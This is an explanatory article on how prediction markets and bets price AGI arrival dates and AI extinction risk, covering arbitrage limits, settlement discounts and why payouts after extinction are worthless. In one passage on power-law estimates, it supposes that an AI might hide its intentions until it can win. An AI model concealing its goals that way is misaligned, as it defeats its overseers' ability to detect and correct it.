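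After a week, prices had also recovered more on questions with an above-average number of traders (33 percent) than on the others (17 percent). The recovery was 47 percent on questions that also appeared on Metaculus and 23 percent on other questions, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. An outside estimate may give traders a reason to trade against the price change. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would resolve after 2025 because very long-run questions are less typical of other platforms. They add that such questions, which would include one about AGI by 2031, may be relatively easy to manipulate.

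### How money moves to accurate traders

Wealth is a poor guide to knowledge on any single question, but it can become a better one as questions resolve. After each question, a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/m if the event happened and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it didn't, where p is the bettor's probability and m is the market price. In the two-person example, if AGI arrives, the optimist's $300 is multiplied by 0.7/0.6 and becomes $350. If the same two people then bet on another question with the same beliefs, its price is 65 percent if AGI arrived and 52.5 percent if it didn't.

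Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, with each trader's share of the wealth as the prior probability that they are right. They simulated 100 traders who started with equal wealth and never changed their beliefs. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who had put its probability near two thirds, and their greater wealth had moved the price toward that figure.

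They also proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes. A forecast's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. The market's total score never exceeds a given trader's by more than ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader who starts with 1 percent, the limit is 4.6. Spread over 1,000 questions, that is negligible, but on a single question the market could give the actual outcome as little as a hundredth of the probability the trader gave it.

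### Logical induction

Research on uncertainty about mathematics offers a more general version of this idea. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices of shares in mathematical statements. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true. The prices change each day while a separate program slowly proves theorems.

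In this setting, a trader is a rule that turns each day's prices into orders. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting only outcomes that the proofs so far allow. A market is a logical inductor if it can't be exploited by any trader that a reasonably fast program can run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such a market.

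Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, sketch why a logical inductor's prices must settle. If a price kept swinging substantially, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The prices also become coherent in the limit, for a similar reason. Suppose one statement implies another but always costs 10 cents more. A trader who sells the first and buys the second every day gains at least 10 cents each time. Since no such trader can exist, the gap has to close.

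Traders also correct the level of prices in this market. Suppose shares in each statement that some distant digit of π is a 7 sold for 30 cents. A trader could sell one share after another and profit as the program worked out the digits, so the price must approach 10 cents. Coherence alone would not require this. The correction depends on a long series of similar questions that eventually get answered.

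The guarantees imply little about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that a reasoner required only to be coherent in the limit could give 100 percent to each of two incompatible statements until it could work out the answer. Their criterion rules out more than coherence in the limit does, but still only over time and with poor bounds on how long it takes. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

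### Questions that resolve once

AI questions with distant resolution dates provide very little of this feedback. Suppose a trader with 1 percent of the money correctly gives 30 percent on a series of questions, while everyone else gives 60 percent. On average, that trader would own half the money after about 25 questions had resolved. If the questions came one after another and each took five years, this would take 125 years. Rothschild and Sethi make a similar point about presidential elections, since each is a unique event.

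The early steps of a date ladder resolve first. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of next year costs 3 cents, and AGI doesn't arrive. A Kelly bettor who gave it a 20 percent chance loses about 18 percent of their wealth, and one who gave it 1 percent gains about 2 percent. Money therefore moves away from people who expected AGI very soon. But someone who expects AGI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2060 may both have given it 1 percent, in which case both gain 2 percent and their relative wealth doesn't change.

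Questions about which company will have the top-ranked model next month resolve often enough to make good forecasters richer. They could then bet more on AGI and catastrophe questions and have more influence on those prices, but skill at predicting rankings may not carry over. People who got rich on sports or cryptocurrency can bet on the same questions, and their money has just as much influence.

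## The case that neither price moves because correction does not pay

Two contradictory prices can both stay where they are when trading on the contradiction costs more than it earns. Liquidity, information and traders' beliefs can determine which price moves only if somebody makes that trade. In Shleifer and Vishny's 1997 theory of the limits of arbitrage, an arbitrageur's capital often comes from outside investors, who may withdraw it if the price gap widens and the position loses money. Arbitrage can therefore be weakest when prices are furthest apart.

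Traders who try to profit from contradictions between AGI questions face simpler limits first. A price gap of a few cents has to make up for fees, the risk that one of the two trades fails, differences between the two questions' rules, and a wait that can last for years.

### Fees, legs, rules and separate accounts

Rothschild and Pennock (2012), in *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, calculated the cost of trading between Intrade and Betfair during the 2012 US presidential campaign. Betfair took 2 to 5 percent of winnings, and Intrade charged $5 a month. Including lost interest, a small trader's costs were typically about 3 percent and at most about 6 percent, before currency conversion and bank charges. According to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, neither Polymarket nor Kalshi charged a fee on its 2024 presidential contract, but fees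 on a smaller exchange, Futuur, were high enough to absorb many of the visible price differences.

One leg can also fill later than the other, or not at all. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded the offers on linked basketball questions during 173 games in February and March 2026. A team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so YES on the larger margin should never cost more than YES on the win. This is the same kind of link as in a date ladder, and the two questions have separate order books. The researchers found 290 occasions on which a trader could have bought both legs for less than $1, and the median one lasted 16 seconds. In about three quarters of them, the best offers covered only 15 shares on average, which at the median return of 1 percent is a profit of about 15 cents.

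Suppose a trader in the AGI ladder buys YES on 2031 for 46 cents, but someone else takes the 41-cent NO offer on 2028 before the trader can. If the next NO offer is at 56 cents, the pair costs $1.02, more than its guaranteed payment.

This is most likely to happen when news arrives, which is also when gaps tend to open. Rothschild and Pennock describe how Betfair traders withdrew their bids on teams to win the 2012 college basketball championship shortly before a semifinal began, and didn't restore them until the game was over. The traders could safely have left some offers in place whatever the result, but most of them were probably watching the semifinal.

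Differences in settlement rules make an arbitrage profit likely rather than certain. The 2024 presidential contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi looked identical, but Polymarket settled when major news networks called the race and Kalshi when the new president took office. A trader with YES on Trump at Polymarket and NO at Kalshi would have lost both bets if the networks had called the election for Harris and Trump had become president anyway. Rothschild and Pennock allowed a 1 percent chance that apparently identical election contracts would pay differently, which costs about a cent per pair. The chance is probably higher for contracts on an AGI announcement, since companies can make vague statements.

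Even when the rules match, a trader cannot net positions across exchanges. Someone who holds YES and NO on the same Polymarket question can turn the pair into a dollar immediately. If the NO share is on Kalshi, neither exchange will combine the two, so the trader has to wait for the question to resolve. If a pair costs 97 cents, $970 buys 1,000 pairs. On one exchange, the trader can immediately turn them into $1,000 and use the money again. Across two exchanges, the same $970 earns $30 once, perhaps after several years. The $1,000 is then paid out on whichever exchange held the winning shares, so the trader has to move some of it before repeating the trade.

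### The return on the AGI ladder

In the hypothetical date ladder, YES on AGI by 2031 and NO on AGI by 2028 cost 87 cents together. At least one of them pays $1 by the end of 2028, provided that the exchange settles the later question as soon as AGI arrives. The guaranteed profit of 13 cents is 14.9 percent of the money spent. How attractive that is depends on the wait:

| Trade | Cost of the pair | Longest wait | Guaranteed return per year |
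|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in December 2026 | 87 cents | 25 months | 6.9% |
| Bought with 19 months left | 87 cents | 19 months | 9.2% |
| Bought in December 2026, each leg 3 cents dearer | 93 cents | 25 months | 3.5% |
| Bought in December 2026, no early settlement | 87 cents | 61 months | 2.8% |
| Kalshi's displayed prices in March 2026 | 97 cents | 24 months | 1.5% |

The last row uses the real ladder on which the price for an AGI announcement before April 2028 was 3 points above the price for one before July. All returns are before fees.

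These returns are also minimums. If AGI arrives in 2027, the YES share pays early and the annual return is higher. If AGI arrives between the two deadlines, both shares pay. A trader who considers that likely has a better reason to buy the pair, but is then relying partly on an opinion about when AGI will arrive.

Arbitrageurs also have other uses for their money. *Semantic Non-Fungibility* simulated a trader who, starting in 2022, always bought the pair of equivalent contracts with the highest guaranteed annual return on any two exchanges and held it until it resolved. After estimated costs, the trader's money grew thirteenfold in 800 days, over 15 trades that lasted less than two months on average. A real trader would have moved the prices and earned less. But anyone who can find even a few such trades has little reason to lock up money for 25 months at 6.9 percent a year. Contradictions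 between AGI dates may therefore be among the last that arbitrageurs correct.

### The settlement discount

Waiting affects individual prices as well as arbitrage. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, use this formula:

price = probability × D(time)

D is the value today of a dollar that the exchange will pay later. It equals 1 if the payment is immediate and falls as the expected wait grows. At 4 percent a year, D is 0.96 for a one-year wait and 0.82 for five years. The settlement discount is the amount by which the price falls below the probability. It compensates traders for the wait and for the risk that the exchange fails or settles the question wrongly.

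For months, a NO share on Polymarket's question "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" cost about 96 cents, which implies a 4 percent chance of his return if the price is read as a probability. But a trader who bought NO could earn only about 4.2 percent for locking up money for most of the year, so the price could have stayed at 96 cents even if every trader was certain that NO would win.

The discount is hard to measure because a price of 96 cents could also reflect real doubt. To separate the two, Gebele and Matthes selected Polymarket questions that ran for at least two weeks and on which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They dropped questions whose prices later reversed sharply. For each length of time before settlement, they took the highest prices, assuming that almost nobody doubted those outcomes, and treated the shortfall from $1 as the discount. The average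 rate was 3.06 percent a year when they used the very highest prices, and 4.36 or 6.89 percent when they used slightly lower ones.

They next tested whether the discount explains why shares in near-certain outcomes tend to look underpriced when settlement is far off. Among shares that cost at least 90 cents, the average amount by which the eventual payment exceeded the price grew by about 1.7 cents for every 100 days until settlement. Dividing each price by its estimated D reduced this slope by 48, 60 or 88 percent, depending on which of the three rates they used. With the highest rate, the remaining slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reductions were similar, 56 to 93 percent, when they estimated the discount from some events and applied it to others.

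The rates may be too high, because any real doubt behind the highest prices counts as part of the discount. Dropping questions that later reversed also removes cases in which doubt was justified. For questions more than 180 days from settlement, correcting for the discount reduced the average squared error of the forecasts by only 0.6 percent. Such questions supplied 8 percent of the daily prices in that test, so applying the rates to AGI by 2031 means extrapolating well beyond most of the data.

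If the rates do apply, they determine how large a contradiction can become before arbitrage is worthwhile. With 25 months to wait, the ladder pair must cost less than about 94, 91 or 87 cents at the three rates, so the 2028 price could be about 6, 9 or 13 points above the 2031 price without attracting an arbitrageur. At the highest rate, the 13-point gap in the hypothetical ladder is only just large enough to justify the trade.

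Interest lowers these limits. Kalshi pays interest on traders' collateral, and Polymarket has introduced a 4 percent annual reward for holding positions in selected long-running markets. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain shares traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, which is consistent with the theory, though the exchanges also differ in their users, fees and questions.

### Discounts that look like contradictions

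Different discounts can put prices in the wrong order even when traders' beliefs are coherent. Suppose an exchange settles every question only at its deadline. Traders give AGI a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028 and 52 percent by the end of 2031, and buyers of YES shares require 4.36 percent a year:

| | Probability | D | Price of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2028 (25 months) | 50% | 0.915 | 45.7 cents |
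| AGI by 2031 (61 months) | 52% | 0.805 | 41.9 cents |

The prices seem to imply that AGI is more likely by 2028 than by 2031. Buying YES on 2031 and NO on 2028 costs 96.2 cents and guarantees $1, which is technically arbitrage. But the trade earns 1.9 percent a year if AGI doesn't arrive by 2028, and 0.8 percent if it does, because the winning share then pays only in 2031. Traders who require 4.36 percent a year won't make this trade, so they won't move either price, and nobody has to change their mind about AGI.

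Early settlement removes this problem. If AGI arrives by 2028, both YES shares then pay on the same day, so impatience is no reason for traders to value the later one less. The prices could still be out of order if the two questions were on different exchanges and only one exchange paid interest.

Prices can also include a discount and still look coherent. If traders can exchange a YES and a NO share for $1 at any time, the formula cannot hold for both sides of a question. When the wait lowers the NO price, it must raise the YES price. Suppose every trader is certain that AGI will not arrive by 2031, and buyers of NO shares require a return of 4.36 percent a year. NO then costs 91.5 cents for 2028 and 80.5 cents for 2031, so YES costs 8.5 and 19.5 cents. An observer would infer an 11 percent chance that AGI arrives in 2029, 2030 or 2031, although every trader believes the chance is zero.

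### Gaps within one exchange

Large contradictions in date ladders are rare. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) examined 282 Polymarket ladders about geopolitical conflicts, such as whether the United States would strike Iran by successive dates. A later date was more than 2 cents cheaper than an earlier one in only 0.6 percent of 12,573 daily snapshots of a ladder's prices.

This is partly because many of these ladders had deadlines a few weeks or months apart, and at 4.36 percent a year, a one-month wait justifies a gap of only about a third of a cent.

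Ordinary traders can also correct a ladder without buying both legs. In the AGI example, someone who wants to bet on AGI by 2028 can buy YES on 2031 for 46 cents instead of YES on 2028 for 59, and the 2031 share pays in every case the 2028 share does, plus others. A skeptic about 2031 should likewise buy NO on 2028, which costs 41 cents instead of 54 and pays sooner. Both traders were going to lock up their money anyway, so the settlement discount doesn't deter them, and they only need to notice the other question. This is a serious objection to the idea that a 13-point gap could last for years, at least on an exchange where many people trade both dates.

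Arbitrage works less well for sets of questions that cover every outcome, because correcting the total price requires trades in many of the questions. Gebele and colleagues reconstructed Polymarket's order books for sampled hours in April and May 2026 and looked for sets that a trader could have bought or sold at a profit after fees. Of 624 such gaps, 366 were open at both the start and end of the sampled hour, so they lasted at least 50 minutes. Most of the others closed quickly, and the median duration among those with mispriced YES shares was about 16 seconds. Gaps were much rarer on the NO side, where Polymarket's share conversion lets traders recover money before the question resolves. This supports the locked-capital explanation, though the researchers could not tell whether arbitrage or some other trade closed any particular gap.

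More trading also seems to help. Tsang and Yang found that arbitrage gaps in Polymarket's 2024 election market narrowed as its volume grew.

### Gaps between exchanges

Price gaps between exchanges have lasted much longer. Rothschild and Pennock compared ten heavily traded contracts that Intrade and Betfair both listed in 2012, and found gaps in all ten, regularly with profits of 1 to 5 percent after estimated costs. On the afternoon of October 3, a trader could buy a contract on Mitt Romney winning the presidency for 19.6 cents on Betfair and sell the same contract for 29.8 cents on Intrade.

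They also traded on such gaps themselves. On each of eight days, they picked one of two contracts at random, bought one leg of it on each exchange, and used the other contract as a comparison. They invested $3,686 in total, at an expected return of 6.38 percent over three months. The gaps did not close, and they widened during the day about as often in the traded contracts as in the comparison contracts.

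One reason was hidden demand from people and programs that watched the market and were ready to trade when somebody else placed an order. Rothschild and Pennock call this a "shadow order book". On Intrade, the researchers could often buy for less than the lowest displayed offer. Twice they bought more shares than the best offer contained, and new offers replaced the old ones within minutes. Moving a price may therefore take several times as much money as the visible order book suggests. Some hidden demand may also come from traders determined to hold a price, such as the one who spent millions supporting Romney on Intrade in the last weeks of his campaign.

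Locked capital can't fully explain these gaps, because 6.38 percent in three months is about 28 percent a year. Rothschild and Pennock estimated that a trader could have made $15,000 to $20,000 over the last few months of the campaign. They suggest that this was too little to interest a large fund, while a small trader would have faced higher fees and the possibility that Intrade would fail.

The 2024 election produced similar results with far more money involved. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* found that prices for identical contracts diverged across exchanges, and that arbitrage opportunities peaked in the last two weeks before Election Day. If the main obstacle were waiting for contracts to pay out, gaps should have shrunk as the election approached, but they widened in both 2012 and 2024. Heavy trading by people who use only one exchange could pull prices apart faster than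 arbitrageurs can move money between exchanges.

*Semantic Non-Fungibility* reports that Polymarket's and Kalshi's prices for a Trump victory differed by about 3 cents on average before election night, and at times by as much as 7 cents. Two weeks before the election, a guaranteed profit of 3 cents on 97 cents amounted to an annualized return of more than 100 percent if the winning contract paid on election night, but only about 13 percent if it paid at the inauguration in January.

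The study's broader data cover more than 100,000 events on ten exchanges, from 2018 to August 2025. To find equivalent questions, the researchers sorted the events by topic and overlapping dates, compared each one with the 20 most similar texts, and had a language model check the settlement rules. About 6 percent of events had an equivalent or logically linked question on another exchange. Seven of the ten exchanges had good enough price records. Even among the most heavily traded pairs and sets, prices were typically 2 to 4 percent away from agreement after estimated trading costs.

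Pairs of equivalent questions tended to offer a guaranteed profit either almost all the time, usually because one exchange's price stayed above the other's, or almost never, because costs absorbed the difference. Gebele and Matthes attribute the lasting gaps to market structure and not to disagreement about the events, but the data don't show what traders on each exchange believed. If American users of Kalshi and foreign users of Polymarket disagreed about the events, high arbitrage costs would let each group set its own price, and the same gaps would appear. The cost estimates also rely on typical spreads, so some of the measured profits may not have been available to a trader placing real orders.

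### How much traders earned

The estimate by Saguillo and colleagues that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket in one year seems to contradict the idea that correction does not pay. Nearly all of it, however, came from trades within a single question or a single set of outcomes:

| Type of trade | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| YES and NO on the same question | $10.6 million |
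| Several outcomes in the same set | $29.0 million |
| Separate linked markets | $0.095 million |

Separate linked markets, the kind most relevant to AGI questions, contributed about a quarter of 1 percent. The researchers had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election, and it marked 1,576 as dependent. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and a manual check to 13. Many of the rejected pairs were only loosely connected, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency. In others, the model had confused different elections. The researchers found completed arbitrage in only a few of the 13 pairs.

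The search could not find contradictions in a date ladder because it compared only markets with the same end date. It also required certain outcomes in one market to match certain outcomes in the other exactly, whereas AGI by 2028 implies AGI by 2031 but not the reverse. The $95,000 therefore doesn't include everything traders earned from linked questions.

saguillo2000, Kiffer and colleagues, in *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions*, a summary of the same study, call its profit figures an upper bound. The figures assume that traders held their shares until the questions resolved, and leave out the cost of doing so.

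Gebele and colleagues later found a far smaller total, $291,424, for Polymarket questions that resolved in the same year. Unlike Saguillo and colleagues, they left out trades in YES and NO on the same question, because Polymarket shows both sides of a single order book. In a week of the exchange's data from May 2026, containing more than 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches between the two sides. A trader can still pay less than $1 for the pair by buying YES at 50 cents and then NO at 47 cents twenty minutes later, after the price has moved. Saguillo and colleagues would count that as arbitrage, but the trader took a risk between the two purchases, and the two prices may never have contradicted each other.

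Leaving out those trades removes only $10.6 million, and the remaining $29 million is still about a hundred times the later estimate. Two other differences explain the gap. Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases over a window of roughly half an hour to an hour, while Gebele and colleagues required a trader to complete the set within ten minutes, or to convert shares within about ten seconds of buying them. Saguillo and colleagues also counted trades that skipped very unlikely outcomes, and estimated what the missing shares would have cost. Suppose a trader covers three AI companies for 93 cents and skips "any other company", which costs 2 cents. The trade will probably make 7 cents, but it loses all 93 cents if another company wins.

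The higher figure therefore includes some profits from ordinary risk-taking, and the lower one leaves out arbitrageurs who built their positions slowly or ignored negligible risks. The true figure is probably between the two, but neither study could observe what the traders intended.

Gebele and colleagues' results for their full sample also show that traders preferred opportunities that returned their money early. They attribute about $1.09 million of profit to trades in which share conversion returned money before the question resolved, and only $32,000 to complete sets that traders had to hold until resolution. Yet most of the gaps in their order-book data required traders to wait for resolution.

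## Why prices on AI catastrophe are hard to correct by betting

Traders who won't wait 25 months for a few cents have even less reason to buy a YES share on human extinction, which would pay $1 only when nobody is alive to spend it. A selfish trader therefore values the share at close to zero, however likely they think extinction is. So does a trader who planned to give the winnings away, because the money could no longer help anyone.

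Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares the problem to a manager who asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays for accurate answers only after the quarter ends, the most profitable answer is zero, whatever the true risk, because the firm won't pay anyone if it goes bankrupt.

### The payoff table with extinction

On Manifold, a commenter noticed that a question about human extinction from any cause before 2030 was priced lower than one about AI wiping out humanity. Extinction caused by AI is also extinction, so the prices were incoherent. The commenter blamed the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it.

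Suppose YES on extinction from any cause costs 4 cents and NO on extinction from AI costs 91. The pair costs 95 cents:

| What happens before 2030 | YES on any cause pays | NO on AI pays | Total on paper | Money anyone can spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | $1 | $0 | $1 | $0 |
| Something else causes extinction | $1 | $1 | $2 | $0 |
| Humanity survives | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The trade guarantees a profit of at least 5 cents only on paper, because the guarantee fails in the first two rows. A trader who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, and who would otherwise have spent the 95 cents while they could, expects to get back 90 cents of usable money and so lose 5 cents.

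A selfish trader can leave out the YES share because it pays nothing if humanity survives, the only outcome that matters to them. NO on AI alone costs 91 cents and pays the same dollar if humanity survives, for a profit of 9 cents instead of 5. These purchases push the AI price down from 9 percent toward 4, while nobody buys the YES share, which would push the other price up. The two prices can become coherent at the lower figure even if the higher one was right.

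The linked questions about when AGI will arrive have a milder form of this problem. If AGI arrives by 2028, the guaranteed dollar comes from the YES share on AGI by 2031. That dollar is useful only if the exchange pays it before any catastrophe that AGI causes.

### Why the bias is downward

Many traders would otherwise put the money in other investments, which would also be worthless after extinction. These traders compare only what each investment earns if humanity survives, so even one who puts the risk of extinction at 30 percent may buy NO at 80 cents.

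The settlement discount limits how far such traders push the price down. If they require a return of 4.36 percent a year, a NO share that pays $1 in 37 months is worth about 88 cents to them, so they stop buying when the YES price falls to 12 percent. Below that, they have no reason to buy either side, whether they think the risk is 0.1 percent or 30 percent. Their buying can therefore lower an extinction price but can't raise one that is too low. Traders who already own NO shares can raise it by selling them to spend the money before extinction, but only until they run out of shares.

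A trader might also buy YES hoping to sell it at a higher price after alarming news. The next buyer faces the same problem, so someone must eventually want the share for a reason other than its payout, perhaps to publicize the danger. *Bets on an Extreme Future* discusses bets on how people will bet later and Hanson's idea of a market in tickets to survival shelters. A ticket is valuable in a disaster because it may save its holder's life, but it is worth little against an AI that can reach the shelters.

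The bias spreads to linked prices through the product rule. Suppose the catastrophe in the earlier example is extinction, with prices of 60 percent for AGI by 2040, 20 percent for extinction given AGI, and 5 percent for extinction. A trader making the 93-cent arbitrage no longer needs the 5-cent YES share on extinction, because the other two legs, NO on AGI and NO on extinction given AGI, cost 88 cents and still pay $1 in every outcome with survivors.

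Selfish traders therefore buy only those two. The price of extinction given AGI falls and the AGI price falls slightly, but the extinction price stays at 5 percent. If the AGI price barely moves, the three prices become coherent when the conditional price falls to about 8.3 percent. When traders could collect after the catastrophe, a well-funded conditional market instead raised the catastrophe price to 11.4 percent.

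Extinction risk can distort the price of a question that doesn't mention extinction. Suppose traders think that AGI has a 15 percent chance of causing extinction and a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with survivors. The correct price for catastrophe given AGI is 20 percent, but traders who count only the outcomes they survive would price it at 5/85, or about 6 percent.

### Markets on AI extinction

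James Dillard's question on Manifold, "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100", stood at 14 percent in June 2026, with 814 traders betting mana, the site's play money. With real money, hardly anyone would have a financial reason to correct the price. At a discount rate of 4.36 percent a year, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 4 cents today, so even a trader who is certain that humanity will survive would not pay 86 cents for NO.

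*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* argues that prices on Manifold's extinction questions "trade more like opinion polls" because people who bet YES would be dead if they won, and people who bet NO can earn more elsewhere.

A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called many of the questions listed there "mana-weighted polls". Kendiukhov, who created several of them, warned that one had no traders yet, so its probabilities were meaningless, and that many others were illiquid. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had only nine traders by May 2026. Its probabilities were 55 percent for Anthropic, 48 percent for OpenAI and 35 percent for Google DeepMind, and the listed answers added up to at least 365 percent. The question's first rule refers to the single organization most causally responsible, although some shared responsibility could justify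 a total above 100 percent.

Two other Manifold questions avoid the worthless payoff by covering only worlds with survivors. One is about what level of risk experts will believe was correct to assess in 2023, if humanity survives to 2100. It stood at 38 percent in September 2025, with 17 traders. Its creator plans to poll experts in 2100 about the chance, as of 2023, of AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. The experts will know that humanity survived, which may make the danger look smaller than it was. A commenter also asked what happens if the creator is dead by then. The other question, *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, is void if humanity is extinct. Its traders have a reason to be accurate, but its prices don't measure how likely survival is.

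Metaculus gives forecasters scores instead of payoffs, but the scores have the same weakness. A forecaster who answers close to zero gets an excellent score if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, nobody is left to read the score. A comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, apparently from Metaculus's staff, says the site encourages people to give their true beliefs on such questions. In October 2025, *Human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017) showed a 1 percent chance of extinction from any cause, far below Manifold's later 14 percent for AI alone. In the same month, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) showed 2 percent. If AGI is almost certain to arrive by 2095, the forecast for 2100 should be nearly 2 percent or higher. Rounding may account for the difference, but if it doesn't, nobody can profit by correcting it.

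### Lesser catastrophes and warning signs

Shares in a catastrophe market keep their value if the trader survives, money is still usable and the exchange can pay. A disaster with a million deaths would probably meet these conditions. Manifold's market *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* had eight traders in February 2026. Its prices implied a 3 percent chance before 2030 and 78 percent before 2100. With so few traders, these prices are weak evidence about AI, but a trader who expects such a disaster could gain by bidding up the price.

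Larger disasters are harder to price. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which requires the deaths to occur in less than three months, stood at 5 percent in March 2025, with seven traders. In a comment there, someone who was apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, argued that in most such cases humans would go extinct. The price would then mainly reflect the narrower possibility that AI kills hundreds of millions of people and Manifold still settles the question. On another Manifold question, about AI killing a billion people, a commenter doubted that the site would survive and suggested asking instead about a sudden disaster with at least 100 deaths.

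Small disasters are easier to bet on, but someone has to work out what those bets imply about extinction. Scrooge McDuck proposes using a power law, in which the chance of a disaster falls by a constant factor each time its size is multiplied by a given amount. Suppose markets give a 60 percent chance of an AI disaster with at least 100 deaths and a 30 percent chance of one with at least 10,000. If the chance keeps halving with every hundredfold increase in deaths, it is 15 percent for at least a million deaths, 7.5 percent for at least 100 million, and just under 4 percent for extinction.

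Yudkowsky's comment points to the weakness of this method. If an AI capable of killing half a billion people would usually kill everyone, the largest disasters don't follow the pattern of the smaller ones. An AI that hides its intentions until it can win might cause no small disasters at all. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports a Metaculus forecast of a closely related probability, the chance that an extreme AI disaster would wipe out most of humanity. The median was 50 percent, with lower and upper quantiles of 15 and 87.5 percent. Across that range, a 10 percent chance of an extreme disaster implies a 1.5 to 8.75 percent chance of losing most of humanity.

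People do bet large sums on dramatic effects of AI that survivors can check. In August 2026, three people who expect explosive growth put up $60,000 against $240,000 from two skeptics. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the three win if US output per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet on whether the world economy changes dramatically by 2044, for better or worse. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The investors pay in advance, so the other side doesn't have to trust them, but that side must still survive to collect.

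### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on extinction can work if the doubter pays immediately and the pessimist repays them only if the world survives. An early version of this idea, called "uninsurance", appears in Econlib (2012). The best-known example is the 2017 bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before January 1, 2030.

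Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, although he would almost certainly be unable to collect. If either man dies, his claim or debt passes to his heirs, but Yudkowsky's heir owes nothing unless they inherit more than $200 from him.

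Suppose safe savings earn 2 percent a year above inflation. Caplan's $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030, so for him the bet beats saving on average if he puts the chance of survival above 129/200, or about 65 percent. Yudkowsky gains if he puts the risk above 35 percent. But the bet isn't a reliable measure of belief, because an ordinary lender couldn't collect after extinction either. If Yudkowsky could borrow at less than 5.5 percent above inflation, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years, a loan would be cheaper than the bet whatever he believed. Caplan regards it mainly as a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent. When Caplan (2017) announced the bet, a reader pointed out that he was also taking the risk of not being paid.

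*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* shows how much that second risk matters. In 2024, a donor named Vasco sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. In return, Colbourn promised to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn put the chance of extinction by then at roughly half, so he expected to roughly break even. Vasco put the risk of extinction at one in ten million per year but expected to receive only 90 percent of the bet's potential benefits, so doubts about payment affected his calculation far more than extinction did.

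Colbourn's attempts to reassure other bettors show why the bets stay small. He had been told that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable, and escrow would tie up money he wanted to use. An exchange prevents default by making both sides deposit their stakes in advance, but a pessimist who receives $10,000 and has to lock up $20,000 has $10,000 less to spend before the catastrophe they expect. A reader of the Econlib post made the related point that people who can borrow only up to what they own could sell everything and spend the proceeds without betting.

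Colbourn also wanted to show publicly that he was serious, which makes the odds a poor guide to his beliefs. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a further bet with him, for $250 now against $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Caplan asks why people who expect extinction don't borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. One answer is that they might be wrong and would then still owe the money.

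### Reading the risk from interest rates

The bond market lets people borrow on a much larger scale. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of very powerful AI should raise real interest rates whether it makes people rich or kills them. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Lenders then have to offer savers a higher rate. A standard approximation is:

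real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + (dislike of uneven spending × growth in spending)

If impatience is 1 percent, expected growth is 2 percent and the coefficient for dislike of uneven spending is 1, the interest rate is 3 percent. Adding a 10 percent annual risk of extinction raises it to 13 percent. Expected growth of 12 percent with no extinction risk also gives 13 percent, so you can't tell from a high rate alone whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe.

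In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The argument is more useful for ruling out high estimates of the risk than for checking low ones. A 5 percent chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years adds only about 0.17 percentage points to the rate, which ordinary changes in inflation expectations or government borrowing could easily hide.

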